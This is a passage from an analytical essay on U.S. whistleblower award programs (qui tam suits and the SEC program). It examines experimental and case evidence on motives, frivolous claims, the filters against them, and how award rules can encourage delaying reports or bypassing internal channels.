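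The best evidence that payment displaces moral motives comes from an experiment in which employees decided whether to report their actual colleagues. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (2023), Fiorin worked with the Afghan education ministry in 2018 to telephone 2,040 employees of 151 schools. Surveyors read each person a list of ten colleagues and asked which of them had missed work. Fiorin randomly offered some employees about $1.30, roughly two hours' pay, for each absent colleague they named. He also varied whether employees believed the ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees.

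| What employees believed about their answers | Reported someone, no reward | Reported someone, reward |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry might punish absentees | 15% | 10% |
| The ministry would never see the names | 6% | 12% |

The reward reduced reporting by about a third when a report could harm a colleague, but nearly doubled it when it could not. Without a reward, employees were more willing to report if their answers might have consequences, so many of them evidently wanted the ministry to act. For people like this, M depends on whether the report succeeds.

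A later survey in the schools supports a moral explanation. About 42% of employees thought it was wrong to report a colleague's absence for no reward, while 69% thought it was wrong to do so for money. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most employees thought it was wrong to report for money. According to Fiorin, the reward did not make the reports less accurate, so the missing reports were probably no less accurate than the others.

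### Why the results differ

Harm to the wrongdoer is a better explanation than reward size for the difference between the Afghan schools and the laboratories. In the laboratory, a stranger lost a few dollars or points, while in the schools a colleague the employee knew by name could lose part of a salary or even a job. Fiorin's comparison supports this explanation, because removing the threat of punishment reversed the effect of the reward among similar employees in the same schools. Reward size does not explain the difference, because all of these rewards were small and Fiorin's was worth more, relative to local pay, than the €0.20 gain that more than doubled reporting in Germany.

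Loyalty also seems to matter more outside the laboratory. Dungan, Young and Waytz found that people who cared more about loyalty were less likely to report wrongdoing, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. People who do arithmetic together for a few minutes are unlikely to form attachments as strong as those in a small Afghan community or at a company where someone has worked for ten years.

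The American programs differ from both settings. An insider usually reports a company or its executives, which may feel less like betraying a friend, although innocent coworkers can lose their jobs because of an investigation. The awards are also far larger. Fiorin acknowledges that a bigger reward might have increased reporting even when a report could lead to punishment.

The earlier estimates suggest that crowding out would reduce reporting by the insider with $300,000 in savings only if the offer of money lowered M by more than about $150,000. A much smaller loss of moral motive could outweigh the award where suits are worth little, such as those over fraud against the Environmental Protection Agency, which average only about $8,000. Crowding out is therefore most plausible where awards are small or unlikely. None of these experiments offered awards as large as the American programs can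 pay, so the claim that large awards overcome crowding out is still mostly theoretical.

The form of a reward and who offers it may also matter. Shipman (2015) reports on research by Eileen Taylor and others at two American universities, in which strong protection from retaliation encouraged employees to report problems inside their company, but money did not necessarily do so. In *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, an experiment with 295 American adults, Guthrie and Taylor (2017) found that a low threat of retaliation made people more willing to report because it increased their trust. An employee who distrusts the company may also doubt its promise of money, a problem that an award from the government largely avoids.

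Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower. Prosocial rewards made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash. There was weak evidence that prosocial rewards worked by making reporting seem more moral, and no such evidence for cash. Prosocial rewards could help companies that want to avoid crowding out moral motives, but someone who expects to lose a career also needs compensation.

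### What whistleblowers say about their motives

Real whistleblowers say money mattered much less to them than the laboratory results would suggest. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes interviews by Kesselheim and colleagues with 26 drug company relators. All 26 denied being motivated by the award, and the leading motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. But they had all filed the kind of suit that pays an award, when they could have told the government about the fraud without suing. Their answers may explain why they first objected to the fraud better than why they later sued.

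People also have good reasons to play down their interest in money. A whistleblower who admits to wanting an award makes it easier for the employer to attack them and may lose public sympathy. In the survey by Feldman and Lobel, participants predicted that they would report more readily than other people would, which suggests they had a flattering view of themselves. Case IQ's *Should Companies Offer Incentives to Internal Whistleblowers?* cites a 2011 survey of American workers in which only about one in 20 said a monetary reward would motivate them to report. Yet rewards of a few dollars or less changed the decisions of at least three in ten participants in most of the laboratory conditions. Laboratory participants risked no retaliation, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large to accept the survey answers without question.

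Beri and Baker tried to avoid this problem by studying cases from the outside. They took a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to judge which motives were present. Where possible, he also considered colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing but stayed silent.

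| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 (33%) | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 (27%) | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 (27%) | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 (3%) | 19 | 10 |

Many whistleblowers had more than one motive, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who may have acted solely for money.

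The 27% figure is a poor guide to the effect of awards. It includes people who expected money from their own organization, such as an auditor whose job is to find wrongdoing. Only five of the 30 (17%) hoped for money from elsewhere. But few of the 30 had any prospect of an award, so financial motives could hardly have been common, whatever people thought about money. Beri and Baker count four who used a legal process that could have paid them, but one, John Barnett, had filed a retaliation complaint, which compensates a person for mistreatment. The other three sued under the False Claims Act, and two of them succeeded. A fifth of the cases came from the intelligence industry, where people who leaked secrets to journalists could expect prosecution instead of payment.

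The high figure for moral motives may also be inflated, because news reports and interviews favor stories about conscience, and advocates are more likely to publicize people they admire. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to reduce this bias, but those accounts can't show with certainty what someone was thinking. They acknowledge that they sampled famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded.

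Even a perfect record of whistleblowers' motives would omit the people who stayed silent but would have reported for an award. Suppose 100 employees each witness a fraud in an industry without awards. Ten report it out of conscience, 40 would report it only for a large award, and 50 would not report it for any amount. Interviews with the ten would suggest that only conscience matters, although an award could increase the number of reports fivefold. The interviews also could not show whether an award would have discouraged some of the ten from reporting.

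Beri and Baker do not treat their results as evidence against awards. They rely on a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier, who found that rewards generally increase reporting in experiments but that the evidence on whether they crowd out moral motives is conflicting. An award can also help people act on moral motives by making up for lost income when they want to report but cannot afford to lose their jobs.

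### Whether people trust a paid witness less

Even if an award doesn't weaken a whistleblower's own motives, it might make other people take the report less seriously. Butler and colleagues found no sign of this among the members of the public in their experiment. When the public knew about its losses, 63% sent a smiling face to whistleblowers who received a reward, and 39% sent one to those who did not. None of the 42 people who could judge a paid whistleblower sent a frowning face, compared with three of the 36 who could judge an unpaid one. These groups are small, and some people may have been expressing how they felt about the whole experiment.

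The same participants also judged four real cases. Their approval was highest for the whistleblower at the hospital company Tenet, who had received money, and lowest for the one at the energy company Enron, who had not. The cases differ in many other ways, including how directly the fraud affected the public, so payment may have had little to do with these opinions.

Coworkers may be less forgiving of paid whistleblowers. The Afghan employees were considering reports about people they worked with, and payment made many more of them disapprove. But whistleblowers often face hostility at work even without an award. In at least 47% of the cases Beri and Baker studied, whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of losing social standing, and most of them had no prospect of payment.

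People may also respond less strongly to a paid report. In the German experiment, the player who received the information took an average of 66 points from the wrongdoer when the informant was unpaid, 34 when the informant earned the small reward, and 42 when the informant earned the large one. Reports in this experiment were always true, so the players could not have been worried about lies. Perhaps they thought a paid informant cared less about the offense. Only the difference between no reward and the small reward was statistically significant, and fewer than 20 people made the decision in each condition.

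No participant in these experiments had to judge whether a paid witness was telling the truth, as jurors do. A relator's financial interest is hard to hide at trial, and defense lawyers can use it to attack the relator's honesty. Juries have still found for relators, including in the *Tyson* case against a health insurer and the Texas case now before the Fifth Circuit. These verdicts show that jurors can believe a witness who stands to receive an award, but not how many other cases failed because jurors distrusted the relator. The risk should be smaller when the evidence does not depend on the relator's word, as with a bill for an operation that never took place.

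## Frivolous and weak claims, and how they are filtered

Reports and award claims fail for at least four reasons, although critics of awards often call any failed report frivolous. Some reports are knowingly false, such as an accusation that an employee invents to hurt a manager. Others are sincere but wrong, as when a clerk mistakes a lawful discount for a kickback. A true report may lack enough proof because documents have disappeared or nobody else will testify. Some people also apply to the SEC for an award in a case that their tip did not help.

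Lies, honest mistakes and weak evidence call for different remedies. Punishing liars does not prevent honest mistakes, and it may frighten people whose true reports are hard to prove. Among the critics whom Dey and colleagues cite, Bok warned in 1980 that whistleblowers may want revenge for past slights, which could lead some of them to lie, whereas Miceli and Near wrote in 1992 that whistleblowers often misjudge what they have seen. Neither the SEC's annual report nor the Justice Department's statistics include a count of knowingly false reports, so both sides of the debate argue from failure rates, which combine lies with mistakes and weak evidence.

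### How many qui tam suits fail

Fewer than 30% of the 1,926 suits for which Dey and colleagues had court documents ended in a settlement. The researchers say this suggests that most suits lack merit "(or sufficiently strong evidence)." These are different failings, because an allegation without strong evidence may still be true.

The employee's rank made only a modest difference. Rank-and-file employees' suits settled 25% of the time, middle managers' 28% and senior managers' 33%. Senior managers know more about why the company acts as it does, so they should have done much better if most suits failed because employees misunderstood what they saw. Among public companies, senior managers did worst, at 17%, but they filed so few suits that chance could explain either of their figures.

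The Justice Department joins about a quarter of all suits. Suppose it joins 25 out of 100 and 23 of those settle. If fewer than 30 settle overall, at most six of the 75 suits it declined settle.

The department also declines suits for reasons other than weakness. David Freeman Engstrom, the Stanford law professor who obtained the list of suits that Dey and colleagues later used, found in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013) that the department's choices also depend on its resources, on court rulings that limit its power to stop collusive settlements, and on who the defendant is. According to Stanford Law School, he found that the department was less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or leading defense contractors. These companies can afford long legal battles, so a department short of lawyers might avoid even a strong case against them.

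A relator with a true allegation may give up after the government declines to intervene, because continuing alone costs too much. Other suits end because someone else filed first or the defendant went bankrupt. The sealed suits missing from the sample may also be stronger than average, since long investigations more often end in intervention.

A settlement also does not prove that the allegation was true. A company may pay a modest sum because a trial would cost more, or because losing could exclude it from government contracts. The settlement rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of suits whose allegations are true.

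### What declined suits bring in

Declined suits produce enough money to suggest that they are not nearly all baseless. In fiscal 2025 they produced $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments, 43% of the qui tam total and almost twice the previous record. The TAF Coalition, which supports relators, called this impressive but acknowledged that large judgments still on appeal made up much of it.

The judgment against the drugmaker Janssen accounts for about $1.64 billion, or 72%. A jury found that Janssen had caused 159,574 false claims through its marketing of HIV drugs. Damages came to $360 million after tripling, and penalties of $8,000 per claim added $1.28 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janssen Liability Increased to $1.6 Billion in Drug Fraud Suit* (2025). The Justice Department later told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several errors in his opinion and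 jury instructions, according to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP*.

A $290 million judgment against the pharmacy benefit manager CVS Caremark is also on appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that the judgment relies on a new reading of the regulations that only the relator has put forward. Declined suits other than these two produced about $360 million. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) puts the two judgments at a combined $1.8 billion or so, which would leave nearly $500 million for the other suits. Either figure is in line with the totals for declined suits in 2024 ($312 million) and 2023 ($500 million).

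The government had collected even less. Relators' awards in declined cases came to $44 million in fiscal 2025, which implies collections of between $150 million and $180 million at the usual award share of 25% to 30%.

Earlier years are better evidence that some declined suits have merit. From fiscal 1987 to 2024, declined suits produced $5.6 billion, and relators received $1.3 billion, or 24%, according to the Justice Department. Relators are paid only from money collected, so defendants must have paid most of the $5.6 billion. In 2022, the previous record year, relators received 29% of the $1.2 billion from declined suits.

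Still, the department seems to pick out the most valuable suits. Before 2025, the suits it declined brought in only 10% of qui tam money. If it declined three-quarters of all suits, the average suit it joined brought in about 27 times as much as the average one it declined. Part of that gap reflects the size of the frauds and the help of government lawyers rather than the truth of the allegations.

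### The filters on a qui tam suit

The first filter is the lawyer, whom every relator needs. Most firms work for a contingency fee, a share of the award if the client wins and nothing otherwise. Suppose a firm expects to spend $500,000 worth of time on a case and takes 40% of an award equal to 25% of the recovery. Its fee is then 10% of the recovery. If it wins, the defendant also has to pay its reasonable costs, assumed here to be the full $500,000.

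| Case | Chance of winning | Recovery | Firm's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and small | 90% | $2 million | $630,000 |
| Weak and medium-sized | 5% | $20 million | $125,000 |
| Very weak and enormous | 2% | $400 million | $810,000 |

The firm would accept the strong, small case and turn down the weak, medium-sized one. But it would also accept a case with a 2% chance of winning if the possible recovery were large enough. Contingency fees therefore stop most lies and mistakes, but they are least effective against accusations involving huge sums. They also exclude true reports that are hard to prove.

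The next filter is the pleading rules, which require anyone who alleges fraud in federal court to describe it in detail, usually by stating who did what, when, where and how. This requirement stops people who only suspect a fraud, and it makes lying harder because a liar has to invent details that investigators can check. It can also defeat a truthful insider, such as a nurse who watches doctors order useless scans but never sees the bills that the hospital sends to Medicare.

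The first-to-file rule and the public-disclosure bar are meant to screen out reports that add nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* describes the first as barring "copycat or piggyback" suits and the second as barring suits "based on old news." Without these rules, dozens of people could seek a share of the same recovery after every large scandal. Neither rule tests whether an allegation is true, so a false allegation passes both if it is new. The first-to-file rule can also block a well-documented suit because someone else filed a day earlier.

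The government can also ask the court to dismiss a suit. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to join the case but years later sought its dismissal, partly because of the burden of producing documents. The Supreme Court ruled that the department may seek dismissal even long after the seal period if it first joins the case, and that judges should grant the request in all but exceptional cases.

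Dismissal by the Justice Department is potentially the strongest filter, since it can end a suit before a defendant spends millions of dollars on a defense. But the department rarely uses it, according to Li's *Revisiting the False Claims Act* (2025). A dismissal takes government lawyers' time, while letting a relator continue requires little from the department and may bring in money. Li proposes allowing a declined suit to proceed only if its merits are similar to those of cases the government starts itself. This test would stop more weak suits, but it could also have stopped some of the suits that produced the $5.6 billion.

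A relator who loses a case the government declined to join may have to pay the defendant's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. This rule discourages dishonest claims without punishing people for honest mistakes or weak evidence, though it is less of a deterrent if the relator has no money to pay.

A rule that made every losing relator pay the defendant's legal costs would stop far more suits, including ones with true allegations. If a defense costs $1 million and 81.5% of suits fail, a typical relator would expect to pay $815,000. That is more than the average award of about $710,000 per suit estimated earlier, even before counting any damage to the relator's career.

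### The filters on SEC tips and award claims

Since anyone can send the SEC a tip for free, most of the filtering happens inside the agency. Staff have to spend time reading a weak tip, but they can set it aside without contacting the company, so it harms the accused much less than a weak lawsuit would. Anyone who knowingly lies to the SEC loses any right to an award and risks prosecution.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied award claims from 275 people and granted awards to 48. Denials had already made up most of its final orders on such claims for years.

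| Period | Denials as a share of final orders |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 58% |
| 2023 | 75% |
| 2024 | 67% |
| 2025, to 4 September | 83% |

A Law360 article suggests that the increase in denials may reflect efforts to discourage frivolous and duplicate claims, and points to the two people who sent thousands of tips. Tips are separate from award claims, so these tips raise the number of denials only if the senders also apply for awards in completed cases.

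Many denied claims probably involve true information. An accurate tip earns no award if the staff never use it, and the people who were denied an award in May 2025 because they went to the press first had not been dishonest.

The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025, fewer than 2% of the number it denied awards. Persistent abuse therefore seems limited to a small group, although each of them can take up a lot of staff time. The bar does not address knowingly false tips from people who never apply for an award. It mainly helps by speeding up payment to people with valid claims.

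### Repeat relators and specialist lawyers

Critics are especially suspicious of people who file one suit after another. In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, Engstrom (2012) found that these "professional" relators, who investigate from outside instead of reporting on their own employers, filed nearly one-fifth of all qui tam suits. They won less often than people who sued once, but recovered substantially more when they won.

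The government can recover more money even when a smaller share of suits succeeds. If one group wins 30 of 100 suits worth $2 million each, it brings in $60 million. If another wins 15 of 100 suits worth $10 million each, it brings in $150 million. But the second group also files 85 unsuccessful suits instead of 70, and the defendants and the Justice Department bear their costs.

Engstrom's data end before the recent growth of data miners. The TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department appears to attribute the rise in filings to data miners using AI. If software makes it easy to turn public records into complaints, a relator can file many more weak ones. Larger recoveries offset the failures of earlier repeat relators, but that may not continue, because many of the recent suits concern pandemic loans, which are often small. It is too early to judge most of the newest suits by their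 results.

*Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) recounts Engstrom's finding that business competitors often succeeded in their suits but recovered small amounts. Engstrom suggested that competitors may use the False Claims Act as one weapon in a wider commercial dispute and care less about maximizing the recovery. Their motives may be worse than a typical insider's even though their suits are more likely to succeed, so a selfish motive is a poor sign that a claim is false.

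Engstrom also found that specialist law firms won more often and exposed larger frauds than less experienced ones, which contradicts the idea that specialists mainly bring nuisance suits. It is unclear how much of their success comes from skill, because people with strong evidence may seek out the best-known firms.

A few firms dominate the SEC program too, as Platt argued in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). These firms reject many potential clients, which saves the SEC work. But the public can't see whom they turn away or why, and like other contingency-fee lawyers, they have a reason to reject true reports of small violations. An insider without a well-known lawyer can still send a tip, but may find it harder to get the staff's attention.

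### When larger awards attract false reports

A larger award makes both honesty and lying more profitable. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much more likely a true report is to succeed, and on what happens to people who lie. A simplified version of the decision, ignoring moral motives and the wait for payment, shows how these interact. An honest insider reports if

p·A − e·F > C

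and a liar reports if

q·A − r·F > k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Award if the report succeeds |
| p, q | Chance that a true report succeeds, and that a false one does |
| F | Penalty for lying |
| e, r | Chance that an honest person is wrongly punished, and that a liar is punished |
| C | Honest insider's career and retaliation cost |
| k | Liar's cost of making the report |

The award has to be large enough to persuade the honest insider but too small to tempt the liar:

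(C + e·F)/p < A < (k + r·F)/q

Suppose C is $200,000 and a true report has a 25% chance of success. The honest insider needs an award of at least $800,000. Suppose a liar spends $10,000 on a report and has a 2% chance of winning and a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty. The liar will file for any award above $750,000, so any award large enough to attract the insider also attracts the liar. The table shows how the result changes, assuming that courts never punish honest people.

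| Situation | Honest insider needs | Lying pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $800,000 | $750,000 |
| Penalty for lying tripled | $800,000 | $1.25 million |
| False reports half as likely to succeed | $800,000 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of retaliation doubled | $1.6 million | $750,000 |
| Stricter proof halves both chances of success | $1.6 million | $1.5 million |

Tougher penalties or more accurate courts create a range of awards that works. Worse retaliation eliminates that range unless the penalty for lying rises above $440,000. A stricter standard of proof doesn't help if it blocks the same proportion of true and false reports.

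These results agree with the fuller model by Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. Harsh penalties are dangerous where courts are inaccurate, because courts may punish honest people. With a $300,000 penalty and a one-in-five chance of wrongful punishment, the insider in the example would need $1.04 million instead of $800,000.

False reports probably have a low chance of earning a reward in the American programs. A liar has to deceive investigators who can demand the company's records, and the SEC pays an award only if sanctions exceed $1 million. The programs are weakest when a qui tam defendant settles to avoid the cost of a trial, because a false claim can then earn money without being proven. Buccirossi and colleagues note that false reports have not been a major problem in several American programs. Evidence from court rulings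 that made suits more valuable is consistent with this.

Penalties for lying have no effect on careless people who believe their own accusations. For them r is zero, and filing pays whenever the award exceeds k/q, the cost of filing divided by the chance of success. If filing costs $10,000 and has a 2% chance of success, the award must exceed $500,000. If software cuts the cost to $1,000, that threshold falls to $50,000. Cheaper complaints could therefore increase mistaken suits even if the award and the number of liars stayed the same.

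### The quality of reports that earn nothing

A high failure rate is evidence against awards only if unpaid reports fail less often. In the most direct comparison, Fiorin's experiment in Afghan schools, paid reports were no less accurate than unpaid ones, but the $1.30 payment was far too small to show whether an award of millions would tempt someone to lie. The study of unemployment benefits suggests that at least some unpaid safety complaints are sound, but it did not compare them with paid ones.

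Justice Department statistics allow a rough comparison between qui tam suits and cases that had no relator. Since fiscal 1987, the department has opened 7,573 False Claims Act matters from its own investigations and from referrals, and these produced $24.7 billion. The 18,253 qui tam suits produced $61.0 billion. Both groups average about $3.3 million per case. If awards had mainly attracted baseless suits, the qui tam average should be much lower, particularly since officials have usually screened a referral before the department receives it.

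The comparison can't be used to measure how often each kind of case fails. A few very large settlements can keep an average high even when thousands of suits are worthless, and relators may know about larger frauds than government auditors find. The qui tam total also includes the unpaid Janssen judgment, but the two averages remain within 2% of each other if fiscal 2025 is left out.

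## Whether rewards delay reports or bypass internal channels

A late report does less good because the fraud has had longer to harm people. But both programs set the award as a share of the money recovered, so an insider who lets a fraud grow may earn more than one who reports it at once. The SEC adds to this incentive to wait by paying nothing when sanctions are $1 million or less. Companies also complain that awards encourage employees to go to the government before their employer has had a chance to fix the problem.

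### When waiting pays

Suppose a fraud adds $2 million a year to the eventual sanction, and an insider discovers it at the end of its first year. The award is 30% of the sanction. Each year there is a 30% chance that someone else reports first, leaving the insider with nothing. An insider who reports immediately receives 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. If the insider waits a year, the sanction grows to $4 million, but the chance of still being first is 70%, so the expected award is 0.7 × 0.3 × $4 million, or $840,000.

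The last two columns of the table show the expected award if the SEC cuts the share for anyone who waits. All the figures apply only if the case succeeds and the wrongdoer pays in full.

| Age of fraud when reported | Sanction | Chance of still being first | Full 30% share | Share cut to 25% | Share cut to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2 million | 100% | $600,000 | – | – |
| 2 years | $4 million | 70% | $840,000 | $700,000 | $560,000 |
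| 3 years | $6 million | 49% | $882,000 | $735,000 | $588,000 |
| 4 years | $8 million | 34% | $823,000 | $686,000 | $549,000 |
| 5 years | $10 million | 24% | $720,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |

If the SEC does not cut awards for delay, an insider who cares only about money waits two years and gains 47% on average. Cutting the award rate to 25% still leaves waiting worthwhile, but cutting it to 20% does not. The SEC would have to cut the award by almost a third to remove the incentive to wait.

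More generally, if the sanction so far is S, each year adds g, and the yearly chance that someone else reports is r, another year's wait pays if

(1 − r)(S + g) > S, or S < g(1 − r)/r

In the example, an insider gains financially from waiting only until the sanction reaches about $4.7 million. An insider who discovers an older fraud, already worth $5 million in sanctions, would do better to report it immediately. The incentive to wait is therefore strongest when a fraud is new, which is also when a report could prevent the most harm.

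The SEC's threshold strengthens the incentive to wait when a fraud is very new. After three months, the fraud in the example would bring a sanction of only $500,000 and no award, so the insider would lose no award by waiting, even if a coworker was likely to report first. Some reports of small frauds will still qualify, because the threshold applies to the final sanctions, which can include large penalties and cover fraud that continues during the investigation. But the insider can't know in advance whether a report will qualify.

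### Why fear of being second is not enough

Under the False Claims Act's first-to-file rule, a relator who waits can lose the right to sue if someone else files a related suit first. The SEC's program is less strict, but someone who repeats what another person has already told the agency is not entitled to an award, according to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*.

Depoorter and De Mot (2006), in *Whistle Blowing*, formally modeled the race among whistleblowers to report fraud under the False Claims Act. They concluded that basing awards on the amount recovered lets frauds run longer than is best for society. They argued that competition only partly corrects this because stigma and damaged job prospects deter other potential whistleblowers.

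In the example, if fear of retaliation keeps coworkers quiet and the yearly chance that one of them reports falls from 30% to 10%, the insider gains by waiting until the sanction reaches $18 million, after nine years. If the chance rises to 50%, the insider gains nothing by waiting even one year. Protecting employees from retaliation should therefore speed up reports even from someone who wants only money, because their coworkers become more likely to report first. Awards give each insider a reason to wait, but they also make it more likely that another insider will report first, which is a reason to report sooner.

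Time limits rule out the longest delays. A relator must normally sue within six years of a violation, or within three years of when the responsible federal official learned of it or should have, but no more than ten years after the violation. If a six-year limit applied in the example, the recovery would stop growing at $12 million, because each year the oldest claims would expire as new ones arose. An insider whose coworkers stayed silent would file after six years instead of nine. The limit would not discourage a wait of one or two years.

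Waiting has other risks. An employee who leaves the company loses access to its documents, and a tip no longer counts as voluntary once the SEC has asked that person about the subject. Someone who stays silent for years while working on the fraudulent accounts may also look like a participant. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the tipster had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

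### Award cuts for unreasonable delay

The SEC also reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay, up from three the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). If each reduced award went to one person, the cuts affected about one in six of the 48 recipients. The cuts continued in 2026. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) departed from the staff's recommendation and awarded about $1 million to someone whose tip had alerted the staff to the misconduct but who had reported too late.

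A tipster who delays also loses the presumption of a maximum award in smaller cases. In the example, an insider who reports at once can expect the full 30%. One who waits until the third year could receive as little as 10%, which would lower the expected award from $882,000 to $294,000.

How well this deters delay depends on how long a delay the SEC tolerates. Constantine Cannon's *And Yet Another Round of SEC Whistleblower Awards* (2026) notes that the agency typically penalizes delays of more than a year, because it also encourages employees to try to resolve problems internally. Waiting a year without a penalty would raise the expected award in the example by 40%, but insiders can't safely count on avoiding one. In June 2026, according to Constantine Cannon, the SEC reduced an award to $20 million because the recipient had waited roughly ten months.

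The SEC blacks out the percentages in its published orders, so outsiders can't tell whether the cuts come close to the one-third needed in the example. The cuts can also discourage people who have already delayed from reporting at all. Suppose a frightened employee has kept quiet for two years about a fraud that would now bring a $6 million sanction. The award would be $1.8 million at 30% but only $600,000 at 10%. If the employee needs $1 million to make up for a lost career and expects the lower award, they might never report.

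### The tip that came before the money

Rusting and Wanamaker (2025), in *Can Whistleblowers Report Too Early?*, argue that the SEC's program can penalize people for stopping a fraud before it does much harm. Their example is Paul Zindell, a retired newspaper owner who had invested with the brokerage McGinn Smith. The SEC was already suing McGinn Smith for defrauding investors and had frozen its assets when Zindell reported that the firm was planning another scheme. His information led to a contempt order and an injunction, but the SEC denied him an award.

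During the appeal, Judge de Alba asked whether Zindell would have been better off if he had waited "until the fraudsters got away with it a little bit more." The SEC's lawyer, Stephen Yoder, agreed. He said Zindell had done the right thing, but that Congress had not chosen to reward everyone whose information the agency uses.

In *John Doe v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the SEC's finding that Zindell's information was not the basis for the success of its case and had not contributed significantly to it. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent. Rusting and Wanamaker, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, read too much into the decision when they say the court ruled against Zindell because his report brought in no sanctions, which is a broader reason than the judges gave.

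They argue more broadly that a percentage of the sanctions is worth nothing if the SEC stops a scheme before anyone loses money and has no penalty to collect. They suggest that the SEC could have given Zindell a small percentage of the money it collected from McGinn Smith, but this would have been possible only because there was already a larger case. When an employee exposes a scheme at the planning stage, there would usually be no larger case to fund an award.

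Whistleblowers who report early can still receive a high award percentage. In June 2026, the SEC granted 30% to a chief compliance officer who had promptly reported an ongoing investment scheme, according to Outten & Golden. But the agency had not yet collected any sanctions, so the officer received no money at the time.

### Whether awards have delayed reports

The incentive to wait is clear in theory, but there is little evidence of how often people act on it. Hellegaard reports that in the experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, participants thought a whistleblower was more likely to wait for the fraud to grow if the program had a minimum threshold. However, the case was fictional, and the scenario drew their attention to the threshold.

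The SEC's orders describe delays, but the motives are unclear. According to the SEC, one person who received about $3.5 million in July 2026 had waited at least 27 months, including about a year after learning of the program and hiring a lawyer. The prospect of an award could have influenced the delay during that last year, but not during the 15 months or so before it. In another 2026 order, the SEC penalized someone who waited about 33 months, until after leaving the job. That delay looks more like fear of retaliation than a plan to increase the award.

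A good test would compare how long insiders who could earn an award and similar insiders who could not took to report misconduct after discovering it, but nobody appears to have published one. Awards might shorten the average delay by persuading some people to report early when they would otherwise have hesitated for years.

### The dispute over telling the company first

When the SEC wrote its rules in 2011, companies wanted employees to report internally before they could qualify for an award. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had required public companies to set up procedures for handling complaints about their accounting. Businesses had spent money on these systems and feared that employees would ignore them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that the rule would undermine corporate compliance programs. *Dodd Frank Whistleblower Program Blown Opportunity*, an article from the same period,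 predicted that internal reporting would deteriorate and that thousands of meritless tips would flood the SEC. It proposed making internal reporting compulsory, with exceptions, for example, for employees whose company had no effective compliance program.

The companies' argument for compulsory internal reporting was reasonable, since a manager who hears about a false invoice can sometimes correct it the same day, while an SEC case takes years. But requiring it would also warn a dishonest manager and identify the employee who complained.

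The SEC (2011) noted that commenters were sharply divided and decided not to require internal reports, but it added incentives for them. If an employee reports internally and then gives the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. If a coworker contacts the SEC on day 50 and the employee does so on day 100, the employee still counts as first. Under the SEC (2021) rules, an employee whose complaint prompts a company investigation can get credit for the findings if the company passes them to the agency. Internal reporting also counts toward a higher award percentage. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced no awards for interference with internal systems.

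The 120-day period is a deadline for most employees, but compliance officers, auditors and some others whose job is to handle such problems must usually wait 120 days after reporting internally before they can seek an award. The SEC rules make an exception if the person reasonably believes that going to the agency is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to investors. The compliance officer who received a 30% award in June 2026 qualified under this exception.

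The D.C. Circuit's *Jane Doe v. SEC* (2026) shows that an employee who reports internally but waits to contact the SEC can be denied an award. Doe complained inside her company, which told the government about her allegations, and the SEC investigated and collected a penalty. She contacted the agency only afterward, and it denied her an award because she had missed the deadline. She argued that she had not known she needed to report to the SEC herself, but the court would not consider this because she had not raised it with the agency. Her complaint had apparently done what companies say they want from internal reports, but a lawyer advising an employee in her position would recommend contacting the SEC as well.

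### Digital Realty v. Somers

Protection from retaliation gives employees another reason to contact the SEC early. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. The SEC's 2011 rules had extended the law's protection to employees who reported only internally, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. The SEC (2020) later amended its rules to protect only employees who report to the agency in writing before the retaliation.

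Employees of public companies who report only to a manager can still sue under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Dodd-Frank allows at least six years to go to court and doubles the back pay. Someone who earned $150,000 a year and was out of work for two years could recover $300,000 in lost pay under Sarbanes-Oxley and $600,000 under Dodd-Frank.

The ruling fits badly with the 120-day rule. An employee who complains to a manager on Monday and is fired on Friday still has almost four months to report to the SEC and keep Monday's date for an award claim, but can no longer get Dodd-Frank protection against that firing. The safest course is to write to the SEC before telling the employer or on the same day.

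### How many told their employer first

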